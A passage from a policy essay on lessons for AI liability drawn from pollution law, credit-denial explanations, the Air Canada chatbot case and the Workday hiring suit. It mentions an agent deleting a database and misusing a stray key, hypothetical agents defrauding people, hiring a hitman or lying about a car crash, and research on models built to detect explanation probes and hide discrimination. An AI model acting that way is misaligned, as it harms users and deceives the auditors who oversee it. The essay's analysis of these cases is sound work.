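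This is better evidence for Shavell's prediction about limited assets than the spill studies, because the ruling was not a response to pollution in particular regions. The effect is modest, but the ruling removed only one layer of liability. Subsidiaries still had to pay for their own cleanups as far as their assets allowed, and separate federal rules on handling waste stayed in force.

Even large companies can run out of money under Superfund. Cleaning up a priority site costs $43 million on average, but Akey and Appel mention a $4.8 billion claim against Lyondell Chemical, which filed for bankruptcy, and the EPA recovered a fraction of it. Companies that can afford to pay don't always take care, either. Akey and Appel also cite *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2017), a study of the chemical company DuPont, as arguing that firms know about their liability for pollution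 but that it does not necessarily deter them.

A later ruling, *Apex Oil* (2008), had the opposite effect to *Bestfoods*. The court decided that some cleanup duties survive bankruptcy, so a failing company's lenders could lose money because of its pollution. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) found that lenders then charged more to companies close to bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question, and that those companies polluted less. A firm with little left to lose may therefore still take care if the law puts at risk the money of someone who can influence it.

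### What publishing the figures changed

Recorded releases have fallen since factories began reporting them. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* reports an early drop of more than 45% for over 300 chemicals. According to the EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025), releases fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023, and by 21% in the last nine of those years. They rose towards the end of that period, however, from 3.05 billion pounds in 2021 to 3.35 billion in 2023, according to Borst's E&E News article *EPA* (2025). Part of that rise may reflect a change in who reports, since natural gas processing plants first had to report for 2022.

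Nobody knows how much of the long fall in releases the inventory caused. It covers only plants that have to report, so it cannot show what those plants would have released if they had not had to. Other rules also changed. During the 1990s, for instance, fourteen states began requiring factories to draw up their own plans for reducing toxic chemicals.

Electric utilities illustrate the difficulty. Yearly releases into the air fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023. According to EPA figures, utilities accounted for 138 million pounds of that drop, mainly because they released less hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Only utilities that burn coal or oil have to report. A power station that converts to natural gas does release less acid, but it also drops out of the inventory. Cheap gas is a more likely reason for converting than public embarrassment.

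Investors seem to react to the figures. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* reports that earlier studies of share prices suggest the shares of dirty companies do worse than expected given the market's performance. A listed company may therefore lose market value because of its pollution even where the law imposes no charge.

The evidence about neighbours is weaker. Alberini and Austin thought that factories might take more care where more residents belonged to environmental groups, but in the 1998 study the relationship changed direction between calculations. Residents who care about pollution may also report more spills, which would hide any improvement. *Community Characteristics and Changes in Toxic Chemical Releases* (Kalnins and Dowell, 2015) notes that pollution is worst in disadvantaged communities. Those communities are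 often the least able to make a factory change, however much information they have about it.

The *Bestfoods* study also incidentally tests disclosure. Every plant in it reported to the inventory throughout, so companies that released more after the ruling did so on the public record. The increase was nearly three times as large at plants whose parents had publicly traded shares, the companies investors can most easily punish. Investors may even have welcomed the ruling. Around the Supreme Court's hearing of the case, shares in the parents it would affect most gained about 1% relative to other parents. They did not move on the day of the decision, and Akey and Appel think investors had already guessed the outcome. Releases might have risen further without disclosure, but disclosure did not make up for the liability that the court had removed.

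Some of the recorded fall may not be real, because factories report their own releases. The EPA can penalise them for false reports but not for high numbers. Researchers have found inaccuracies but little evidence of widespread cheating. In an audit that the EPA reported in 1998, factories' figures were within 3% of the auditors' for most industries. Earlier research cited by Akey and Appel found that violations were concentrated among plants with small releases, which suggests ignorance more than fraud.

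Accurate reports can still give a false impression of progress. A plant's reported releases fall if it makes less that year, or if it moves waste into categories that don't count as releases, such as recycling, which may or may not be better for anyone's health. The total counts every pound equally, whatever the chemical, so a company can improve its figure by cutting whichever chemicals it releases in the largest amounts. However, in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, a study of circuit board makers, Bui notes that the government has added industries and chemicals since 1987, which makes the fall in releases look smaller than it was.

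### From pounds to models

Pounds released are a poor measure of harm, but AI has no measure even that good. A factory can estimate how much ammonia it released, and an auditor can check the estimate, but a developer cannot report how much deception its model contains, because the answer depends on which situations the testers thought to try. Developers who published a test score would also be tempted to improve the score, much as factories reporting to the inventory are tempted to cut the chemical they release the most pounds of. With AI, it would be harder to tell whether the danger had also fallen.

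The inventory also covers only listed chemicals, and the EPA is still adding to the list. Water Online (2026) reports that factories had to start tracking another of the synthetic chemicals known as PFAS in January 2026, with the first reports due in July 2027. That chemical was already well studied. A similar list for AI would leave out any dangerous behaviour that researchers had not yet recognised.

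The findings on thin assets carry over to AI more easily, because they depend on company law rather than chemistry. A developer could put a risky model in a subsidiary, or leave a start-up to deploy it, for the same reason that a chemical company might hand dangerous work to a smaller firm. Making parent companies or lenders liable for the harm would weaken that incentive. But Superfund has an advantage over ordinary AI lawsuits, because the EPA can bring the claim itself and a poisoned site stays where it is while investigators trace the companies that used it. Someone harmed by an AI agent may have to identify the company to sue before the logs disappear.

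Economists could study either law only because accidents were common and companies had to report them. Between 1987 and 1995, spills at plants injured an average of about 13 people a year in each state, and thousands of factories filed figures every year. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the worst accidents feared from them have not happened, so comparing states or courts could not show how much a liability rule had reduced the risk. Such comparisons might work for smaller accidents, such as deleted databases, if companies had to report those too.

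## Credit scoring: fifty years of compulsory explanation

Since 1976, American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were turned down. Each explanation goes to one applicant and covers one decision, whereas a factory that reports to the Toxics Release Inventory gives the public a yearly total of its chemical releases. Congress designed the lenders' duty for loan officers and paper forms, but it now applies to decisions made with machine-learning models that the lenders themselves may not understand.

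### What an American lender must say

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Two years later it added race, religion and other grounds, along with a duty to give reasons. Regulation B, the rules that implement the Act, applies that duty to any "adverse action". Refusing an application is the usual example, but closing an account or cutting one customer's credit limit also counts. The lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant, and must either give its reasons or tell her how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the main factors the lender actually used, but the lender does not have to explain why a factor predicts repayment. If a lender breaks the Act, an applicant can sue for her losses plus punitive damages of up to $10,000.

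The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file on the applicant. It applies to landlords, employers and insurers as well as lenders. Anyone who uses a credit score in the decision must disclose it, along with the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. The lender must also name the company that supplied the report, so the applicant knows where to dispute a mistake (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Her rights may differ if the lender obtained the same information, such as her rental history, from a source other than a consumer report.

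Machine learning made these duties harder to meet. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, told lenders they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022). This went further than requiring an explanation, because lenders would have to stop making credit decisions with models they could not explain.

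A second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with vague reasons. Regulation B's sample form lists 23 reasons and a space for others, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The CFPB warned lenders against ticking whichever reason came closest. If a model refused someone because of her profession, for instance, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably break the law, even if the lender thought profession and income were related. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to give details such as the type of shop. In 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit limits partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

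The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and the official commentary on Regulation B already required lenders to disclose the actual reasons for a refusal. The withdrawal leaves lenders without a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply that duty to machine learning. It also removes a sign to applicants that the CFPB intended to apply it.

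Other regulators have only partly filled the gap. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, including AI that makes credit decisions. The framework mainly covers generative models and agents and leaves other models to earlier guidance (OCC, 2026). It sets no new expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, complained that the framework does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Federal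 law already requires lenders to give applicants something close to that, so the group's other request, independent audits of lending models, would change more.

Colorado is going further than the federal rules. Crosman (2026) writes in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from January 1, 2027, banks there will have to disclose that they used AI, show a rejected customer all the data the AI used and let her correct mistakes. An applicant who sees all the data can find an error that the lender didn't list among its main reasons for rejecting her. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

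### The European right to an explanation

European law started from personal data instead of credit. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The exceptions cover contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

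Credit bureaus seemed to have a way around this, since a bureau calculates the score but a bank makes the decision. In December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, a bureau could refuse to explain an applicant's score on the grounds that it had made no decision, and the bank might be unable to explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

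In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court explained what the information must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied.

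CK went back to court, where an expert proposed a much fuller disclosure that included the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice required something shorter and easier to read. However complex its system, a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the score it sent her did not match the assessment that lost her the contract.

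Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Giving the information to an official makes sense for complex models, because the official sees the underlying material and the applicant gets an account she can read. But under the ruling, the official's task is to decide what to disclose, and it would be more useful to CK if someone also checked that the readable account was true.

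Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a human makes the final decision. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the deployer what part a high-risk AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The right applies only where other European law does not already provide it. Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026, the Act's general start date. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to December 2027 at the latest, without changing the date of Article 86. Because the right depends on that classification, it may be hard to use until those rules apply.

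### From a score to a reason

American and European law both assume that a lender can find out why its model refused someone. This is easy with an old-fashioned scorecard. Each answer on the form earns a fixed number of points, and the lender reports where the applicant lost the most. A modern model may combine hundreds of facts, and the effect of each depends on the others, so no fact is worth a fixed number of points.

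Lenders instead use feature attribution, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. The lender runs the application through the model, then runs versions that replace some of the applicant's facts with those of a reference applicant. It uses the results to calculate how much each fact contributed to the difference between the two applicants' scores. It then ranks the facts that counted against the applicant and turns the top few into sentences for the notice.

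Suppose a model predicts an applicant's chance of default from only two facts, income and the share of their credit card limit in use. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance is above 9%.

| Income | 30% of card limit in use | 90% of card limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 2% | 6% |
| $50,000 | 4% | 10% |
| $30,000 | 8% | 20% |

An applicant who earns $30,000 and uses 90% of her credit limit has a predicted 20% chance of default, so the lender refuses her. It compares her with someone who earns $50,000 and uses 30%, whose predicted chance is 4%. The lender has to attribute the 16-point difference to income and card use, and the share each receives depends on which it changes first. If it starts with income, income accounts for 4 points and card use for 12. If it starts with card use, card use accounts for 6 points and income for 10.

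The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation between players in a game, is the average over every possible order. Here income gets 7 points and card use gets 9, so the notice would list card use first. For a model with *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

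where *S* is a set of other inputs that already have the applicant's values, *v*(*S*) is the model's output in that case, and the sum runs over every such set. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so software such as SHAP, a popular tool for this calculation, usually takes a sample or uses shortcuts that suit the type of model.

The result also depends on the reference applicant. If the lender compares the same woman with someone who earns $80,000 and uses 30% of the limit, income gets 10 points and card use gets 8. Income then becomes the main reason for the refusal, although neither she nor the model has changed. Both calculations are correct, and a lender could defend either choice of reference.

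She can't learn from either ranking how to get the loan. If she cut her card use to 30%, her predicted chance would fall to 8% and the lender would accept her. If she instead raised her income to $50,000, it would be 10% and the lender would still refuse her. An explanation of how different data would have changed the result, which the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case, is more useful to her than a list of main reasons.

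### Whether the reasons are true

The most relevant test of these tools is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, first published in 2022, in which the non-profit research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford University applied commercial and open-source tools to lending models. Among other things, they checked whether changing the features that a tool named changed the model's prediction. Some tools identified features that mattered, but no tool was best on every test, and the results depended on how people used them. A regulator therefore can't approve one product and assume that every notice based on it is accurate.

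The tools may also contradict each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared popular methods on several kinds of data and found that they often disagreed about which features mattered most. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the answers and mostly relied on rules of thumb. A lender can therefore pick the method that gives the least embarrassing reasons, and this need not be dishonest, because no authority has decided which method is right.

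A dishonest lender could do much worse, as Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Both tools feed a model altered versions of a real case, many of which look unlike any real person. The researchers built a model that discriminated against real applicants but decided on harmless grounds whenever it detected an altered record. In one test on German credit data, the model decided by gender, but the explanations could be made to point to a harmless feature. Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed measuring faithfulness by how often an explanation agrees with the system as the inputs change slightly. A lender could fool that measure in a similar way if a regulator tested it on artificial applications.

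Fraud of this kind would be risky for a bank, because an examiner with the model's code and its record of real decisions could discover it. A more common problem is probably that legitimate methods give different reasons for the same decision. This is also harder to punish, since a lender can show that it followed a respectable procedure. As a result, no one can fully enforce the American requirement that reasons be accurate for the most complex models.

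### What the notices have achieved

The duty works best against mistakes in the data. If a notice cites a missed payment that the applicant actually made, she can dispute it without knowing anything about the model. In a Federal Trade Commission study reported to Congress in 2012, about one in five participants disputed an error on a credit report and had a credit bureau correct it. For about 5% of participants, the correction was large enough that they might have got better loan terms. Participants had help checking their reports, so the study doesn't show how many people would act on a notice alone.

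Lenders have less reason of their own to correct these mistakes. A bank loses the money it lent when a borrower can't repay, but when it turns down a reliable customer it loses only the profit on the loan. The notice gives the person most harmed by a wrongful refusal a way to challenge it. It doesn't help someone whom a model wrongly approves for a loan she can't afford, because approvals normally come without reasons.

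The CFPB also described the notices as a tool for preventing and finding discrimination. They probably deter lenders from using factors they would be embarrassed to disclose. But a rejected applicant sees only her own reasons, and discrimination usually shows up in comparisons between applicants. In 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit twenty times his wife's. Explanations of those two decisions could not have shown whether the card's lender, Goldman Sachs, treated women worse in general. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

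A truthful reason for denying credit can also hide discrimination. The Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. An applicant might learn that her employment history counted against her without learning that the model penalises a pattern more common among women. Regulation B recognised claims based on such unequal effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate, until the CFPB removed that test effective July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations are challenging the change in court, in a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). If they lose, an applicant whose notice reveals an unfair proxy could have little recourse under federal lending law.

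Compulsory explanation could leave customers worse off. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022) models two firms competing for customers who want different things, and a government deciding whether to make both firms explain their AI systems fully. When the firms are free to choose, they can use explanations to set themselves apart and attract different customers. In the model, requiring full explanations makes firms and customers worse off under some conditions and is redundant under others.

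This is a reasonable warning against requiring the fullest explanation everywhere, but it is weaker for credit. In the model, an explanation is largely a feature that customers shop for. Few people choose a bank by how well it will explain a refusal, and an applicant may not know that she needs an explanation until a lender has mistakenly refused her the loan. The result is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real borrowers lose out.

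It is harder to judge whether the duty has made lending models safer. It applied to the whole country at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it, as they could for strict liability over toxic waste. Its most plausible effect is on the choice of model, since a lender that must name the main reasons for a decision has a motive to leave out odd data and prefer a model its staff can follow. Attribution software weakens that motive, because the lender can keep a complex model and generate reasons afterwards. On this evidence, the duty has helped people contest decisions, but there is much less reason to think it improved the models.

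### From loans to agents

An agent's actions are harder to explain than a loan decision because nobody can list the relevant factors in advance, as in the PocketOS case. The people an agent harms may also not know that an agent was involved, whereas a rejected applicant knows she was refused.

Feature attribution also becomes less informative. An investigator could calculate how much each word in the agent's files and instructions contributed to its next command, but the result would be a very long list. The investigator would also have no obvious reference case. A lender can swap a low income for an average one, but it is unclear what an average version of a safety rule would be.

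An investigator could still use the method on a few large parts of the situation, such as the failed login, the stray key and the written safety rules. Each could be present or absent, giving eight combinations, and testing each combination 100 times in a copy of the system would take 800 runs. The investigator could then use Shapley values to divide the change in the deletion rate among the three. A developer could learn from this that its agent misuses keys mainly when something blocks its normal route, and could train it differently. That finding would be more useful for safety than a reason written for one customer, but it would not establish why the agent acted as it did on a particular day.

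Lenders that use language models may be tempted to let the model write the notice explaining its own decision. American law requires the notice to give the factors the lender actually used, so a plausible answer would not be enough. A similar rule for agents would stop a company from presenting a confession like the one Crane received as an explanation. If lawmakers also copied the CFPB's 2022 position, companies could not use agents whose actions they could not explain accurately, which at present would rule out most agents. Lawmakers could limit that condition to decisions about particular people, where someone can contest the answer, and rely on other rules for everything else agents do.

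## Air Canada and Workday: answering for a machine as for an agent

A court can sometimes decide who pays for a machine's mistake without an explanation of how the machine works. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia did this in February 2024, in a dispute over the price of two airline tickets. A federal court in California is now hearing a much larger dispute, about software that screens job applicants, and has had more trouble getting the facts.

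### The bereavement fare

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot wrongly said that people who had already travelled could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fares within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its answer included a link to the real policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought a full-price ticket each way, applied for the refund within a week and argued with the airline by email until February. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

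Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which is how people remember the defence. In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

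The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His total for the two tickets is C$10 lower than the prices he lists, so Moffatt should probably have received C$660.88.)

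Rivers needed very little evidence to find the airline careless. Air Canada told him nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so he could not have known whether it used a language model or a prewritten script. His decision doesn't discuss how the airline tested the chatbot. He relied on the contradiction between two parts of the same website and the airline's failure to explain why customers should trust one part more than the other. Although this is called negligence, an airline judged this way would have to pay almost every time its chatbot got a policy wrong, and the customer would need only a screenshot as evidence.

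Air Canada sent an employee to argue over a few hundred dollars, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. A company that prepared a more careful defence might do better. It could answer a claim of negligent misrepresentation by showing that it tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected mistakes quickly, and a court would then have to decide how much testing was enough.

### A hundred rejections

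Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software from 2017 onwards and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

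US discrimination law covers employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The relevant statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates, Workday was their agent and could itself be liable. Lin was deciding only whether Mobley's claims could proceed, so she had to assume that his allegations were true.

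Her rule does not cover every vendor. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire. Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to suppose that a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and that the employers did not know it did so. The lawyer conceded that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable for that discrimination unless the vendor counted as an agent.

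Lin dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination. He had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Lin said he could try again if discovery turned up evidence of intent. She let him proceed with a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whatever its purpose.

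Disparate impact is useful when a system is opaque, because a statistician can measure it from outside. Suppose a screening tool passes 30 of every 100 younger applicants and 18 of every 100 older ones. The older group passes at 60% of the younger group's rate, well below the 80% in the four-fifths rule that pymetrics' auditors used. Working that out doesn't require access to the model, but it does require knowing each applicant's age and whether the tool scored them. But an employer can defend itself against an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and then someone has to find out what the tool was measuring.

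The plaintiffs have won most of the rulings since. On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty across the country to join the age claim as a group. She thought common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantaged them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That July she refused to remove some of those applicants from the group (Elletson, *Workday Can't Shrink Collective Action Alleging AI Hiring Bias*, 2025). In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law protects only existing employees from disparate impact (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday had allegedly acted from its headquarters there (Miller, *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over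 AI tools*, 2026). In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal on the age claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

Proving the claim has gone less well. In January 2026 the plaintiffs told Lin that they were still waiting for Workday's bias audits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), which Lin issued in response, mostly criticised the plaintiffs' own lawyers, who had made little use of their right to see evidence. The lawyers had received Workday's customer list in October but had not sent a subpoena to any employer or other third party. They also seemed to have left batches of documents unopened for months.

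More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports the company's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of these applicants, since each employer decides whether to switch the features on. Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

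That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit about failed job applications will mostly report failed applications, whatever the software did. Workday makes a better point when it says that the data contains no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert therefore did not analyse age. Workday told HR Dive that its tools are not trained to use or identify age, race or disability. This may help a company deny that it meant to discriminate, but the effect on older people is harder to measure if the system never records age. An expert might estimate ages from graduation years on CVs, which is how Mobley says the software could have worked out his age. Lin will hear the arguments on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet found that the software discriminates.

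### Which agent?

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of a website, and the agent in Lin's ruling is Workday, a company that can pay damages, so neither case treated an AI system as an agent.

A hypothetical hotel chain recruits staff with an AI system from an outside supplier. The system promises an applicant free housing, turns down older candidates, and falsely tells another hotel that the applicant was once fired for theft. Under Rivers's reasoning, the chain is liable for the promise because its own tool made it. Under Lin's, the supplier may be liable for the age discrimination because the chain delegated screening to it. A court could deal with the false accusation by treating the AI system as if it were an employee, asking whether it defamed the applicant, and holding the chain liable if it did. This would be vicarious liability, which goes further than either Rivers or Lin went.

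The choice affects who has a reason to fix the system. The hotel chain can switch it off or check its messages, but probably cannot retrain it. If the supplier has to pay, one correction could protect applicants at every hotel that uses the software.

### The case for treating AI as an employee

In their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Samir Chopra and Laurence White made an early case for applying the law of agency to programs, including those that make contracts. A company would answer for what it had authorised a program to do, or had led others to believe it had authorised, as it does with a human representative. In a 2020 article, *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Anat Lior applied a similar analogy to accidents, arguing that the person or company an AI system works for should pay for the harm it does, as an employer would.

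Many legal wrongs depend on a state of mind. In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so a rule that requires intention could let the companies using them escape liability. They proposed judging the programs by objective standards of conduct, or ascribing intentions to them, and holding the people who design and use them responsible. In their view, a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

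This last argument is the most persuasive. Suppose a company's clerks cheat customers out of $100,000 a year while making sales. The company must pay for all of it, however well it chose and supervised the clerks. It then replaces them with an AI agent that cheats customers out of the same amount. If customers must now prove that the company chose or supervised the agent carelessly, and can do so for only a fifth of the losses, the company pays $20,000. Automating saves it $80,000 a year without making its customers any safer.

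### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan thinks that vicarious liability would leave large gaps. He imagines an AI agent that is sent online to buy party supplies but starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds him. If a human employee did this, the fraud would fall outside the scope of the job, and the victim could not recover from the employer. Downloadable models create a wider gap. Once someone runs a model on their own computer, it no longer acts for its developer, just as a young man whom a charity trained for work no longer acts for the charity when he wrongs somebody in a later job.

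Ramakrishnan also thinks vicarious liability distracts courts from what the developer did. If a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, a court might call it careless for inventing the answer. But if the model found the answer in a database that its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, and then a vicarious claim fails even though the developer provided the bad information. The victim could still sue the developer for its own negligence, and Ramakrishnan accepts that the two kinds of claim could coexist, but he thinks the combination would distort safety decisions. A developer worried about hackers could train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or could verify users' identities and give those who pass a model that answers freely. If the developer is liable whenever the model itself behaves unreasonably, it has a reason to prefer the first method,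 even where the second would prevent as much misuse or more.

These examples are mostly about developers. They apply less to deployers, because when a shop uses an AI agent to serve its customers, the agent is clearly working for the shop.

His most serious objection, that it is hard to say what carelessness means for a machine, applies to both. A model may produce a medical diagnosis without any deliberation a court could follow, so the court cannot ask whether the model weighed the risks properly. Some scholars would compare error rates instead. Ramakrishnan replies that once most doctors use a particular model, its error rate becomes the profession's error rate, and by that test the model can never be negligent. In many trades, a court could find the whole industry careless, as an American appeals court did in 1932 with tugboat owners who had not fitted radios. But medicine is a good example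 for his argument because courts have traditionally been more willing to let doctors set their own standard.

Even choosing a comparison is hard for agents that do many kinds of work. Suppose a coding agent wrongly deletes data once in 40,000 tasks, human engineers do it once in 20,000, and the best rival agent does it once in 100,000. Whether the agent seems careless depends on whether a court compares it with the engineers or with the rival. The court would also have to decide whether the same model counts as a different agent when another company supplies the software around it, as Cursor's maker did for PocketOS. And a reliable error rate still would not show whether a particular deletion was careless.

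Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability could give people a remedy for harms that the general duty of care mostly leaves out, such as purely economic losses. In his example, a famous stock trader's parrot escapes and starts making remarks about the market. Someone who loses money by following the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader. If an AI agent cheats someone out of her savings, the ordinary rule likewise gives her no claim, but she could recover if the law treated the fraud as the agent's own wrong and held a principal liable for it. He also mentions a security system that locks an innocent shopper in a store, since the usual claim for false imprisonment requires intent.

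He would fill these gaps by extending negligence. Developers would owe a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a human did it. He justifies this partly on the ground that many developers have already promised governments to guard against such behaviour. The duty could also extend, perhaps in a weaker form, to others who helped cause the problem, such as a testing firm that did its job very badly. Vicarious liability would not cover that firm, because nobody would normally call it the agent's employer.

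### Rhode Island's presumption

Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, starts from the same comparison with a human wrongdoer, but it makes the developer liable even if it took care, as long as neither the user nor anyone who modified the agent is to blame. A developer that had tested its model well would escape liability under Ramakrishnan's duty but not under the bill. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing the bill.

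Under the bill, if a judge or jury would infer from a human's behaviour that the person had a particular intention or belief, they should presume the same of an AI system that behaved that way, unless the developer proves otherwise. Weil presents this as a way to get around doubts about whether AI systems have mental states at all. Ramakrishnan thinks those doubts are misplaced. He argues that an agent that hires a hitman in pursuit of a goal has an intention in the sense that matters to tort law, whether or not it is conscious. The two positions would often lead to the same verdict, since both let a jury judge from what the agent did.

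Judging from behaviour works well when the behaviour is elaborate. An agent that steals identities and then hides the evidence is hard to describe as confused. A single false statement is harder to interpret. Deceit normally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Suppose an AI sales agent opens a file that records a used car's crash, then minutes later tells a buyer that the car has never been in one. Most jurors would conclude that a human salesman who did this was lying. A language model, however, can have the right information in front of it and still produce a false sentence by mistake, in a way that few people would. Because the presumption relies on experience of human liars, courts that apply it will sometimes find deceit where there was only an error.

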